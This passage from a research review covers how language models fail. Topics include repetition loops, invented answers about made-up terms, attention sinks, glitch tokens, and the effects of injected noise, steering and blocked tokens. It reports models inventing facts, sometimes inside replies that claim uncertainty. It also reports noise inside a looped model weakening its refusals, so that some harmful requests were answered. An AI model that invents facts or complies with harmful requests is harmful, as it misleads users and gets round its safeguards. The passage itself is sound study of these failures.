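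A developer who tracked only the repetition rate would therefore see an improvement while the answers became less accurate. Even for loops, randomness may be only a partial fix. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* reports that a higher temperature reduces looping in reasoning models but leaves their replies much longer than necessary.

Ivgi and colleagues also checked whether models fall back on reciting training text word for word. They searched a huge text collection for passages of 8 and 16 tokens from the outputs, and found only stock phrases such as a standard line of Java code. Models that moved on from a list usually repeated it or started another in the same format. One model's list of halogens had begun alternating between gallium and germanium before the model switched to instructions for installing a periodic-table program. The researchers suspect that models recite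 training text only when the input is much stranger than an unanswerable question.

### Whether newer models abstain more

The original experiment treats the Olympic rings, an obscure manga and a made-up artist as sources of the same uncertainty. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) finds instead that not knowing an answer and facing a question that has none are separate problems, which need different warning signals. A model could therefore be good at admitting ignorance and still accept a false premise.

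The closest newer test of false premises is Jung and Gonen's *PhantomBench* (2026). They recombined parts of real names to make 62,411 plausible terms and names, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Dock Hill miners' strike", and kept only those absent from a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Another model judged whether each reply abstained, and every reply that did not abstain counted as an invention. The test doesn't measure repetition, so it covers only one side of the trade-off between invention and repetition.

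Across six widely used chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the invention rate was 16% when the question was whether the thing existed and 33% when it was what the thing meant. The models differed enormously despite their similar sizes, from 7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73% for Gemma 3 12B. Within a family, size had no consistent effect:

| Model | Inventions about the meaning of a made-up term | Inventions about the location of a made-up event, work or place |
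|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 22.8% | 33.3% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 8.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 8.0% | 16.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 13.7% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.9% | 36.2% |

The jump at the largest sizes agrees with the older ordering, but the improvement from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters goes against it. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which tested questions that combine text with images, found that model size had almost no effect on abstention.

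Newer versions weren't reliably better. Gemini 2.5 Flash invented a meaning for 33% of the made-up terms, and Gemini 3.6 Flash did so for 42%. But the rate of inventing dates for made-up events and other named things fell from 38% to 14%.

On questions that do have answers, some of the latest models abstain much more. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) asked models 6,000 difficult factual questions and told them to answer only if they were confident. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among replies that weren't fully correct. GPT-5 at high effort got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about half of all the questions wrongly. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it answered about 22% of all the questions wrongly and declined most of the rest.

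In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), the testing firm behind the benchmark, reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The lowest rates on the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard that autumn were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with those from 2025.

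A model doesn't have to be strong to reach such low rates, because it can decline nearly everything it doesn't know. The tiny MiniCPM5-1B came first on an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1%. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly, but Llama invented descriptions for 30% and Gemma for 58.7%. They declined to describe the rest, about 31% for Llama and less than 3% for Gemma.

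These differences fit the Llama 2 experiments in which the fine-tuning labels determined whether a model guessed or said "I don't know". They also limit what the older ordering can predict. A base model's strength may determine whether it repeats itself or makes things up, but developers can train a chat model to do neither.

### Abstentions that invent, and replies that never finish

Models behaved similarly when asked about made-up subjects and rare real ones, which is some evidence of convergence. Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, dataset and question type. They found a correlation of 0.78 between the rates for made-up and rare subjects, compared with 0.31 between those for made-up and common subjects. Abstentions also took similar forms for made-up and rare subjects, such as admitting uncertainty, suggesting a likely typo or asking for context.

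A reply can both abstain and invent, however. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 replies that abstained and found false information in 17% of them. Asked where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, Mistral 7B replied that it wasn't a widely known incident, then described a collision at Los Angeles airport that never happened. Some models silently replaced a made-up term with a similar-looking real one and explained that instead, as if correcting a typo.

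Reasoning models also failed by hitting the token limit before finishing a reply. GPT-OSS-20B nearly always finished at low reasoning effort. At high effort, it finished 27% of its replies about whether a made-up term existed, 4% of those about what the term meant and none of those about when it originated. As with GPT-5.4's empty replies to random tokens, these figures don't show whether the model was looping.

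Unfinished replies also distort the rate of invented answers. When asked where a made-up term came from, GPT-OSS-20B invented an answer in 73% of finished replies at low effort and 44% at medium effort. But it finished only a quarter of its replies at medium effort, so about 11% of all replies at that setting were inventions and about 75% were runaway reasoning.

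## Interventions inside the network: repeated words, defective tokens and injected noise

The wording of a failed reply often doesn't reveal why it failed, so some researchers inspect or change the network's internal values. They have traced one failure, in which the model goes off track after a long run of a single word, to a few neurons. Their work suggests that failures that look alike can have quite different causes.

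### How a long run of one word derails a model

Language models asked to repeat one word many times often fail and write unrelated text instead. In 2023, researchers reported that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced passages of its training text when this happened. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues worked out a cause in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025), mainly by studying Llama 2 7B.

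Their explanation starts with attention. In each layer, every token collects information from itself and the tokens before it. An attention head gives each of those tokens a weight, and softmax makes the weights add up to one, so the head must assign its full weight even when none of the tokens has useful information. During training, models learn to put much of that weight on the first token, which contributes very little to the result. This is called an attention sink, and it seems to be necessary for fluent writing.

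To use the sink, the network has to recognise the first token. Llama 2 has no direct signal for this, because its position codes capture only the distance between tokens. According to Yona and colleagues, it relies on a side effect of how attention works, and long repetition triggers the same side effect:

1. In the first layer, the heads tend to attend to any token except the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself. Its output contains no information from other tokens, which marks it out.
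2. In the next layer, one or two neurons respond to this mark and add very large values to the token's internal state.
3. Later layers direct their surplus attention to the token with the inflated state.
4. In a long run of one word, each copy attends mostly to other copies, which carry the same information. Mixing identical information gives the same result as not mixing at all, so the copies look like first tokens. The neurons inflate them too, and the surplus attention goes to the copies.

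Creating such false sinks took about 450 repetitions in Llama 1 7B, 1,000 in Llama 2 7B, 1,200 in a Mistral 7B chat model and 4,000 in the chat version of Llama 3 8B.

### Why enough copies look like a single token

Yona and colleagues also prove a convergence theorem. Take a prompt with a fixed beginning, followed by n copies of one token. As n grows, the network's internal state at the last copy gets as close as you like to the state it would compute if that token were the entire input. For the attention step of a one-layer network, the gap between the two is at most

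2rk × exp(δ) / n.

Here k is the number of tokens in the fixed beginning, r is the largest size of the vectors that attention mixes, and δ is a constant that limits how unevenly the network can spread its attention. Ten times as many copies make this upper limit ten times smaller, because the beginning receives a shrinking share of the attention and the identical copies receive the rest. The theorem doesn't cover what the model will write once it can no longer distinguish the two inputs.

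In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026), Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues tested possible causes of the sink separately. They forced the sixteenth token of ordinary passages to attend only to itself. In Llama-3.2-3B, this raised the share of heads that used the token as a sink from 0.1% to 74%. The share also rose in the other four models, though only from 4% to 15% in Mistral 7B. Changing the first token's position code had little effect on the sink in most of the models and never weakened it much.

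They then gave the models 64 copies of a single token without the special marker that usually opens a prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B, every copy had huge internal values. If the second or third token was different, the values were normal from that point on. Three of the five models followed this pattern consistently. It was weaker in Mistral 7B and Pythia-1B and depended on the tokens used.

This may explain why Yona and colleagues needed hundreds or thousands of copies. An ordinary prompt begins with a start marker and an instruction, and information from both mixes into every copy until the copies vastly outnumber them.

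### Switching off the neurons

Yona and colleagues set the output of the neurons they had identified to zero to test whether those neurons caused the large internal values. The values shrank, both at the true first token and in runs of up to 1,200 copies of a token. The same happened in Llama 1, Llama 3 and Mistral, where the neurons are in different positions. This is good evidence that these neurons produce the large values at repeated tokens, but the test did not measure how often the models derailed.

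Removing the neurons' contribution also weakens the normal sink, so the researchers designed a narrower patch. It leaves the first token alone and holds one neuron at its ordinary level for every later token. With the patch, scores on five standard benchmarks changed by less than two percentage points in the three models they tested. They give examples of its effect on long repetition but no success rate.

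The account is incomplete. Some words, including "dust" and "bit", did not create false sinks in Llama 2 no matter how often the test repeated them, and the first layer behaved differently in the other models. Yona and colleagues also do not know how a false sink leads a model to reproduce training text.

The derailed text also has no single typical form. One Llama 1 output moves from the word "poem" to nineteenth-century US history, then repeats the same few sentences about industry and social change, so its ending alone looks like an ordinary repetition loop.

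### Why some models cannot count ten apples

Models also make mistakes with very short runs of a word. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small chat models how many times "apple" appeared in a list that repeated the word ten times. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. The two larger Qwen models were right.

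Attention stayed spread across the apples rather than collapsing onto a few of them. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly it was spread, averaged between 2.04 and 2.17, compared with about 2.30 for a perfectly even spread over ten positions. These averages hardly changed when a banana replaced one apple. The start marker also remained the main target of attention in every layer, as it is in ordinary text.

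Models that gave the wrong count still encoded the correct one internally. Venkatesh trained linear formulas, called probes, to predict the number of words from the internal state. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probes explained over 99% of the variation in the count from the first layer onwards. The error arose later, in a block of neurons about 85–93% of the way through the network, which made the model favour a fixed wrong number over the right one.

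Disabling this block in Llama-3.2-1B changed the answer for lists of 12 and 15 words from 8 to 16, which was still wrong. In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the block's output with its average on lists of different words moved most answers closer to the truth. So the block contributes to the error but isn't its only source. The format also matters, because Llama-3.2-3B counted ten apples correctly when commas or line breaks separated them.

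Venkatesh's results rule out collapsed attention for these short lists, but they don't contradict Yona and colleagues. The models Yona and colleagues tested needed at least 450 copies to form false sinks, far more than the ten used here. The tasks also differ, because a model can miscount a list and still attempt the task it was given. Testing whether the two causes ever combine would require repeating the counting test with hundreds or thousands of words while measuring both attention and the late block.

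The miscounting is also a small example of convergence, with different inputs leading to one default answer. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 for every tested list from 8 to 15 words. The probes could still read the count inside the network, so a model can give the same answer to many inputs even when it has distinguished them internally.

### Random and repeated tokens affect attention differently

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, compared three kinds of 64-token input. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. The table gives the share of heads with a sink.

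| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

Random tokens left most of the sinks in place, though Mistral lost nearly a quarter of them. Repetition eliminated the first-token sink in three models, but this doesn't mean that the mechanism stopped working. Gu and colleagues prove that in models with relative position codes, or none, identical tokens at the start of an input all have identical internal states, so every copy becomes a candidate for the surplus attention. If each token spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the first of 64 tokens would get about 7% on average, far below the threshold. GPT-2 kept most of its sinks, probably because it adds a different position code to each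 token, which makes the copies differ.

These results make a single cause for all repetition unlikely. A long run of one word in the prompt breaks the attention sink and can lead the model to loop. RareTrap's random-token prompts also led Mistral 7B and OLMo-3-7B to write highly repetitive replies, but random tokens mostly leave the sink intact, so a broken sink probably did not start those replies. An observer therefore cannot tell from a loop alone whether the sink broke.

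Both causes may still act in the same reply. A model that starts repeating one symbol for some other reason adds a long run of identical tokens to its own context. After thousands of copies, this run might disrupt the sink and push the model into different behavior. In one RareTrap reply, OLMo-3-7B switched abruptly from repeating a Korean syllable to repeating a lion emoji, but we would need to measure attention during such a reply to tell whether the sink was involved.

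### Glitch tokens

A single token in a prompt can make a model behave strangely, and researchers call such tokens glitch tokens. Training adjusts a token's embedding when the token occurs in the text, so the embedding of a token that hardly ever occurs carries little usable information. The vocabulary contains such rare tokens because developers build it before they train the model, and a string that was common in the text used for the vocabulary may be rare in the training text.

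*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a user asking Text-Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, about the game studio Nitrome. The model answered sensibly when the tokenizer split the name into "Nit" and "rome". When the user left out the space after "The", the tokenizer produced the single token "TheNitrome", and the model wrote about curry.

Li and colleagues tested the vocabularies of seven models, a total of 182,517 entries across three tokenizers. Each model had to repeat each entry in its vocabulary, spell it with hyphens and state its length. The researchers labelled an entry a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks, and they found 7,895. Three of them then sorted the faulty replies into five classes. The ranges below are across the seven models.

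| Class of symptom | Example | Share of failures when repeating | Share of failures when spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | A few brackets become "^^^^" | 30–80% | 8–47% |
| Question repetition | The model writes "Here is the repeated string:" and nothing else | 16–28% | 18–35% |
| Spelling mistake | "wurden" becomes "werden" | 2–27% | 26–47% |
| Hallucinatory completion | "davidjl" becomes "justice" | 1–16% | 3–18% |
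| Incapacity | The model says it cannot help | 0–1% | 0–3% |

The classes partly match the candidate output states. Incapacity is a stock refusal, question repetition includes requests for clarification, and hallucinatory completion resembles invention. But this is only moderate evidence of convergence, because the researchers drew up the classes after reading the replies. The task also determines the class in some cases. Every failure on the length task counts as a hallucinatory completion because a wrong number fits no other class. The researchers define the random characters class as a response to tokens without letters, so it describes the input as well as the output.

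Some of the refusals may not be reading failures. In one example, GPT-4 refused to repeat an offensive word, which suggests that it recognised the word.

The definition of a glitch token is also broad. "Wurden" is a common German verb form, and the list for GPT-3.5 included "hierarchy". Averaged over the models, the labelled tokens made up more than 2% of the text in each of three widely used collections of instructions and chats, so they are unlikely to all be rare strings. Many are probably ordinary tokens that a model of that period spelled or measured poorly.

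None of the five classes covers loops. Replies to glitch tokens averaged 199 tokens, compared with 59 for replies to normal tokens, so some may have contained long repetitions. In one reply, Mistral turned a fragment of a Dutch word into "decesssessessessesspess". Li and colleagues counted this as a hallucinatory completion, although it could equally be the start of degenerate text.

A stricter search still found many defective entries. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, confirmed a glitch token only if the model failed to repeat it with three differently worded prompts. To choose candidates, they used the entropy of the model's prediction when it was about to repeat token t:

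H(t) = −Σ_v P(v) log P(v).

P(v) is the model's probability that the next token is vocabulary entry v. The entropy is zero if one entry has all the probability and highest if every entry is equally likely. The method starts from one token, estimates the entropy of its neighbours in the embedding space, and tests the most promising ones.

In ten models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, an average of 612 of the first 1,000 candidates and 980 of the first 2,000 were glitch tokens. The search targeted tokens that leave the model uncertain, so these rates don't apply to the whole vocabulary. The high yield does suggest that many glitch tokens leave the model unsure what to write, as the theory of default answers would predict for input that carries little information. A search based on uncertainty will be worse at finding tokens that a model misreads with confidence.

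Neither count includes models released after 2024, and the counts can't be applied to newer models because even closely related models have different glitch tokens. In tests by Li and colleagues, the glitch tokens of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which use the same tokenizer, overlapped by 65%, but those of Llama 2 7B and 13B overlapped by only 34%. Whether a token is a glitch token therefore depends on the trained model as well as the vocabulary, so each new model has to be searched separately.

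### Noise added to the internal state

A defective token gives the network poor information through the text. Researchers can also corrupt the information inside the network directly, without changing the text, which lets them control the amount of damage precisely. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, did this with eight looped models, an unusual type that passes its internal state through the same block of layers several times before choosing each token. They added random noise to the state at the last position of the prompt, before the first pass. At a noise level of 4, the added vector is four times as large as the state.

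Five of the models receive the prompt only once, at the start of the loop. They include four versions of a model called Ouro, and their behaviour changed in stages:

| Noise level | Effect on models that receive the prompt once |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 (0.5 for one model) | Answers stay intact |
| 2 | Text is fluent, but the model misreads requests and refuses unreliably |
| 4 and above | Text is broken, or fluent but unrelated to the prompt |

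At noise level 2, the smallest Ouro model refused 25% of safety-related requests, down from 73% without noise. Of the 73 answers that were no longer refusals, 24 responded to a harmless misreading of the request, typically with one word swapped, and 25 began reasoning but never reached an answer. Only 12 complied with the harmful request.

At level 4, the models wrote about mathematics, computer code or invented conversations, and two of them switched to a different script. This unrelated text is of kinds common in training and resembles the broad defaults that other models produce without a chat template. Olszowiec and colleagues call the behavior "prompt amnesia" and suggest that the noise erased the prompt but left the ability to write intact. That explanation is incomplete because the noise affected only the last position, and attention could in principle still have recovered the earlier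 words.

The other three models receive the prompt again on every pass, and noise at level 50 made little difference to them. Much of this is because they always start from a random state and are trained to reach the answer from there. The noise also never touched the copy of the prompt that they receive on each pass, so the experiment shows that they are robust to a bad starting state but doesn't show that they are robust to a damaged prompt. Two of them are base models that gave broken answers to 52% and 36% of adversarial prompts even without noise, so counting failures only at high noise would have wrongly suggested that the noise caused them.

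In the first five models, the output changes abruptly once the internal values move by somewhere between one and four times the size of the state. The noise levels doubled at each step, so the experiment can't show how sharp the change is. The results are also averages over many prompts, so like accuracy curves, they could hide different breaking points for different prompts.

The order of the failures may generalize better than the noise level at which each one occurs. Misreadings with a swapped word appeared before broken text, and the earlier comparison with aphasic patients found a similar order in an ordinary model. In both cases, moderate damage inside the network left the language fluent but changed what it was about.

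### Steering away from words and into other languages

Random noise pushes the internal state in no particular direction. Steering pushes it in a chosen one, usually to strengthen or suppress a concept. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), Candussio, Padovani and colleagues used steering to make Gemma 3 4B play Taboo in Italian, a game in which a player describes a word without using a list of forbidden ones. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the internal state into separate features, to find the feature most active for each forbidden word. As the model wrote, they changed its state h at one late layer to

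h′ = h + α × ‖h‖ × d,

where d is the average direction of those features, ‖h‖ is the size of the state and α sets the strength of the push. Because the push scales with the state, it has a comparable relative effect on every token.

About 56% of the steered descriptions followed the rules, compared with 34% when the model was not given the forbidden words and 91% when the prompt listed them. Human players guessed the target from 31% of the steered descriptions and 23% of those written with the list, so steering did not destroy the meaning. But some steered descriptions mixed in another language, a failure the researchers noted specifically under this condition.

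The model may switch language because the push makes an Italian word less likely, which could leave a foreign word with the same meaning as the next best choice. The change of script in the noise experiment probably has another cause, since random noise doesn't target any word. Language switching may be a recognisable output state missing from the five candidates, but it too could have several causes.

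In *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) found that some variants of their steering method often produced repeated tokens or phrases near the end of replies.

### Blocking the model's preferred words

The last intervention changes only the choice of the next token, not the prompt or the internal computation. In August 2026, Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues introduced *Decoding-Level Taboo*, a stress test that blocks a model's top-ranked token whenever the model is about to start a new word. The decoder must instead take the second-ranked token at the mildest setting and the ninth at the strongest. Once a word has begun, the model can finish it without restriction.

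To measure how hard each block pushes the model, the researchers compare the probabilities of the preferred token and its replacement:

ΔS = log₂(P_preferred / P_chosen).

In the customer-service example from the beginning, at a temperature of 1, looking up the order had a probability of 63.7% and escalating the case 20.2%. Blocking the look-up and escalating the case instead would therefore raise the surprisal by log₂(63.7/20.2), or about 1.7 bits. The increase would have been much larger if the look-up's probability had been close to 100%.

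Kamijo and colleagues first had each model solve school arithmetic problems normally. The table gives the share of the problems a model had solved correctly that it still got right under the test.

| Model | Base version, first choice blocked | Chat version, first choice blocked | Chat version, first eight choices blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 90% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 48% | 30% |
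| OLMo-2-7B | 15% | 45% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 16% | About 5% |

In three of the families, chat training greatly increased the share of correct answers that the models kept. This happened even though the chat models gave their first choices higher probability, so each block pushed them further. Larger models also tended to keep more, but not at every step up in size. The chat version of Qwen2.5 kept 6% of its correct answers at 0.5 billion parameters, 93% at 32 billion and 85% at 72 billion. In Llama, chat training made a clear difference only at 70 billion parameters.

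The effect depended on how many ways there are to say the same thing. Almost no computer programs still worked, because a required word such as "return" has no synonym. On multiple-choice questions, the test sometimes blocked the letter of the correct answer, so those scores are a poor measure of reasoning. When the researchers blocked tokens in the middle of words instead, arithmetic accuracy fell to between 1% and 5%, even for the Gemma model that otherwise performed well.

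Kamijo and colleagues read 64 replies in which the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B failed a problem it had previously solved. They describe three recurring kinds of failure: derailment, in which the model never gives a final answer; repetition loops; and confident wrong answers, which were less common. In one loop, the model kept halving 60 and then 30 while trying to find the average of two times. In another reply, it rewrote 216 as 200 + 16, then 200 + 10 + 6, and continued with longer and longer sums until it ran out of tokens. That reply repeats a pattern but not the exact text, much like Qwen3.5-9B's list of things it could write.

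The three kinds of failure resemble those seen after nonsense prompts and unanswerable questions, which is some evidence that the output states are general. But the paper doesn't report how many replies were of each kind, and the kinds overlap, since a model stuck in a loop also never gives a final answer. All 64 replies came from the chat model that performed worst on the test.

Raising the token limit to 1,024 did not help that model. It still tended to use all the tokens, and the share of answers it kept hardly changed. This does not settle whether the failures would persist on their own, because the decoder was still blocking the model's preferred word at every step and may have blocked the words that would have ended the loop. Testing this would require lifting the block once a loop had started and checking whether the model returned to the problem.

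## Studies of repetition loops: how they start and why they last

Language models got stuck in loops long before developers trained them to reason. Ari Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2020, first released in 2019). They found that always favouring the most probable tokens produces dull, repetitive text, and that each repetition of a phrase makes another more probable. Later research has found several ways for a loop to start, but this feedback seems to be the main reason loops last.

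### How a phrase takes over

An invented example shows how the feedback works. Suppose a model has just written "The river is long." It gives a probability of 30% to writing the sentence again and 10% to each of seven other continuations. Suppose also that every repeat doubles the sentence's probability relative to each alternative. After n repeats, the ratio is r = 3 × 2ⁿ, and at temperature T the probability of another repeat is

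p = r^(1/T) / (r^(1/T) + 7).

| Repeats so far | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 30% | 23% |
| 1 | 84% | 46% | 32% |
| 2 | 95% | 63% | 43% |
| 3 | 99% | 77% | 54% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 87% | 65% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 93% | 75% |
| Chance of six repeats in a row | 44% | 5.5% | 0.8% |

At a temperature of 1, the model will probably stop repeating early. But if it reaches six repeats and the doubling continues, the chance that it ever leaves the loop is about 7%. At a temperature of 1.5, that chance is about 41%. Greedy decoding loops from the start, because 30% is already more than 10%.

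Real loops show a similar climb. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (Liu, Bahja and Lee, 2026) looked at the point in each cycle of a loop where the model was least certain of the next token. The median probability of the top choice at that point rose from 39% to 92% over successive cycles. There was a realistic alternative in 23 of 29 loops at first, but in none of 28 later.

Repeated text can make even a stronger model loop. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small reasoning model, made a mistake in a contest problem, repeated it several times, and later got stuck checking the same sums. The researchers then had QwQ-32B, the larger model whose reasoning OpenThinker3 had learned from, continue this text with greedy decoding. QwQ-32B corrected the mistake in all five attempts when it continued from where the mistake first appeared, but it looped in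 all five when it continued from the start of the final loop. With sampling at a temperature of 0.7, it made progress from that later point in 34 of 50 attempts, so how often the loop persisted depended on the decoding settings.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, suggest that attention sustains the feedback. The models they examined attend mostly to the first and most recent tokens. Once the recent text is repetitive, the repetitions receive most of the remaining attention and make another copy more likely. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is correlational because the researchers did not change the attention to see whether the loop ended.

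### Why loops returned with reasoning models

Loops became rarer as models grew and developers improved the data for chat training. They became common again in reasoning models, whose training data contains many examples of restating a problem, going back and checking. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* tested nine reasoning models on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. It counted a reply as looping if the same sequence of 30 words or tokens occurred at least 20 times. All nine models looped under greedy decoding, including these six:

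| Model | Share of replies that looped |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

The OpenThinker3 models learned from QwQ-32B but loop more often than it does, so the researchers attribute much of the looping to errors in learning. Difficulty also matters. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of replies to the hardest problems and 13% of replies to the easiest. Phi-4-reasoning went against this pattern, often finding the answer to an easy problem and then endlessly repeating that it would now give the answer in plain text.

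One proposed mechanism for repetition loops starts with a step that is hard to learn. Suppose the training text goes back and restates something with probability p = 0.3 and otherwise takes the correct next step. If the model has not learned which of n possible steps is correct, its best prediction gives each a probability of (1 − p)/n. With five possible steps, each gets 14%, while going back keeps its 30%. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable option, so it goes back, reaches the same point and goes back again.

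A model that doesn't know how to proceed falls back on an easy move, and it loops if that move leads back to the same point. This is the same blind guess as in the Llama 2 experiments, applied to one step of reasoning instead of a whole answer. The theory of default answers can therefore help explain how a loop starts, but not why it becomes harder to leave.

The researchers tested the idea by training a small network to navigate simple mazes in which five paths led away from a junction. Under greedy decoding, the network kept going back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal about 5% of the time, compared with 20% for choosing a path at random. With shorter paths, which made the right choice easier to learn, the looping almost disappeared.

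A loop can also start when no step is hard to learn. In a second maze task, the training examples showed random choices among the five paths, with another try after a dead end. The network learned nearly equal probabilities for the paths, but its slight bias towards certain paths persisted from one visit to the next. Under greedy decoding, it kept taking the same wrong paths and succeeded 44% of the time, compared with about 99% when it sampled. Copying earlier choices cannot fully explain this persistence, because the second-ranked path also stayed the same between 60% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never took it.

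A higher temperature fixes the second kind of loop much better than the first. At a temperature of 1, routes in the second task were about as long as a perfect learner's. In a version of the first task that included some exploration, routes were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's, because the network had not learned which path to take.

In the first maze task, the probability of going back did not rise with repetition until the researchers added training examples of endless loops. When these made up 0.1% of the data, the probability rose towards 100% as a loop continued. Large models may learn the same behaviour from the few repetitive documents in their training text. Fine-tuning data seems a less likely source, at least in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, where only 4 of 237,271 training examples were as repetitive as a typical failed reply.

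### Number loops and statement loops

Duan and colleagues created LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to provoke loops. Three of its seven tasks are long calculations, such as finding a square root to hundreds of digits. The other four require keeping track of many steps or conditions, as in moving a tower of 20 disks or working out which of 30 people are lying. A model is in a number loop when it repeats a digit or group of digits for more than 500 tokens, and in a statement loop when it repeats one or more sentences.

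The researchers tested open-weight models at several temperatures, always with a mild repetition penalty. The table shows the share of problems that led to each kind of loop.

| Model | Number loops, T = 0.1 | Number loops, T = 1 | Statement loops, T = 0.1 | Statement loops, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 31% | 15% | 61% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 21% | 11% | 45% | 2% |
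| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 33% | 18% | 8% | 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 20% | 39% | 33% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B (base) | 39% | 20% | 3% | Under 1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (chat) | 50% | 19% | 1% | Under 1% |

Statement loops occurred mainly in reasoning models and nearly disappeared at the higher temperature. Number loops occurred in every type of model and were much harder to remove. This suggests they have different causes. According to Duan and colleagues, statement loops follow a dead end in the reasoning, while number loops arise because a long calculation fills the recent text with repeating digits.

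However, some number loops may be correct answers. One sample problem asks for 700 decimal places of the square root of 99,980,001. The root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer ends in 700 zeros. If a model writes one digit per token, that answer exceeds the 500-token threshold. The number-loop rates are therefore probably too high, and there is no reason to expect a higher temperature to remove all of these "loops".

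The paper also reports no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict the AIME results. But its figures show a decline in the family that both studies tested. At the lowest temperature, the total loop rate of the DeepSeek-distilled Qwen models fell from 92% at 7 billion parameters to 76% at 14 billion and 67% at 32 billion. In the newer Qwen3 reasoning models, the rate was slightly higher at 32 billion than at 8 billion because of number loops. Larger models seem to loop less within some families, but a comparison across families can hide this.

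Before a statement loop reaches exact repetition, the model tends to return to the same ideas in different words, with many sentences that begin with "But" or "Wait". Duan and colleagues built an alarm that scores the model's internal state at each sentence and adds up unusually high scores. It caught 64–76% of loops before exact repetition began, on average about 37 to 51 sentences ahead, but it also raised a false alarm on 24–34% of normal replies.

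The run-up to a loop makes it less clear where the looping state begins than exact repetition suggests. Simple classifiers could distinguish the internal states of looping and normal text with at least 99% accuracy. This shows that an established loop is very different from ordinary reasoning, but it doesn't rule out intermediate states.

### Tasks that ask for a list

Liu and colleagues found loops in a task with no difficult mathematics. They trained three models with 4 or 8 billion parameters to review stories of 4,000 to 8,000 words on 14 criteria. Models trained to write only the review completed nearly all of them. Those trained to reason first completed between 86% and 91%. Across six sets of runs, 3,551 of the 4,007 incomplete reviews, or 88.6%, contained loops. This figure covers only incomplete reviews, so the completed ones may have had other failures.

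Most of these loops were sensible sentences repeated hundreds of times, such as a comment on how the story handles time. About 96% arose on three criteria that require the model to list examples, most often narrative pacing. When two models looped on the same story, they looped on the same criterion in 86–97% of cases, compared with 56–77% expected by chance. The task and the story therefore helped determine where loops began, even across model families.

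On 200 stories, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 14.5% to 4.5%. This fixed 25 of the 29 loops but caused five new ones. The scores in the model's reviews also agreed slightly less well with the reference scores.

Lists also trigger repetition loops in Google's Gemma 4 chat models. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* distinguishes two forms. In a tight loop, the model repeats a short phrase word for word. In a soft loop, the list continues but its entries become identical. Asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" for all the rest. The numbering was still correct, so a detector that looks only for identical lines would miss the loop. As in earlier experiments with lists, repetition came last.

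### What editing neurons can fix

The Gemma researchers looked for neurons that made the next token of a loop more likely. They then changed the model's weights to switch these neurons off, amplify them or reverse their effect. The final test used new random seeds and six prompts, four of them reworded from prompts known to cause loops.

| Model | Edit | Loops in 96 replies before | Loops in 96 replies after |
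|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | One neuron reversed, one amplified | 6 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Three neurons switched off | 18 | 2 |
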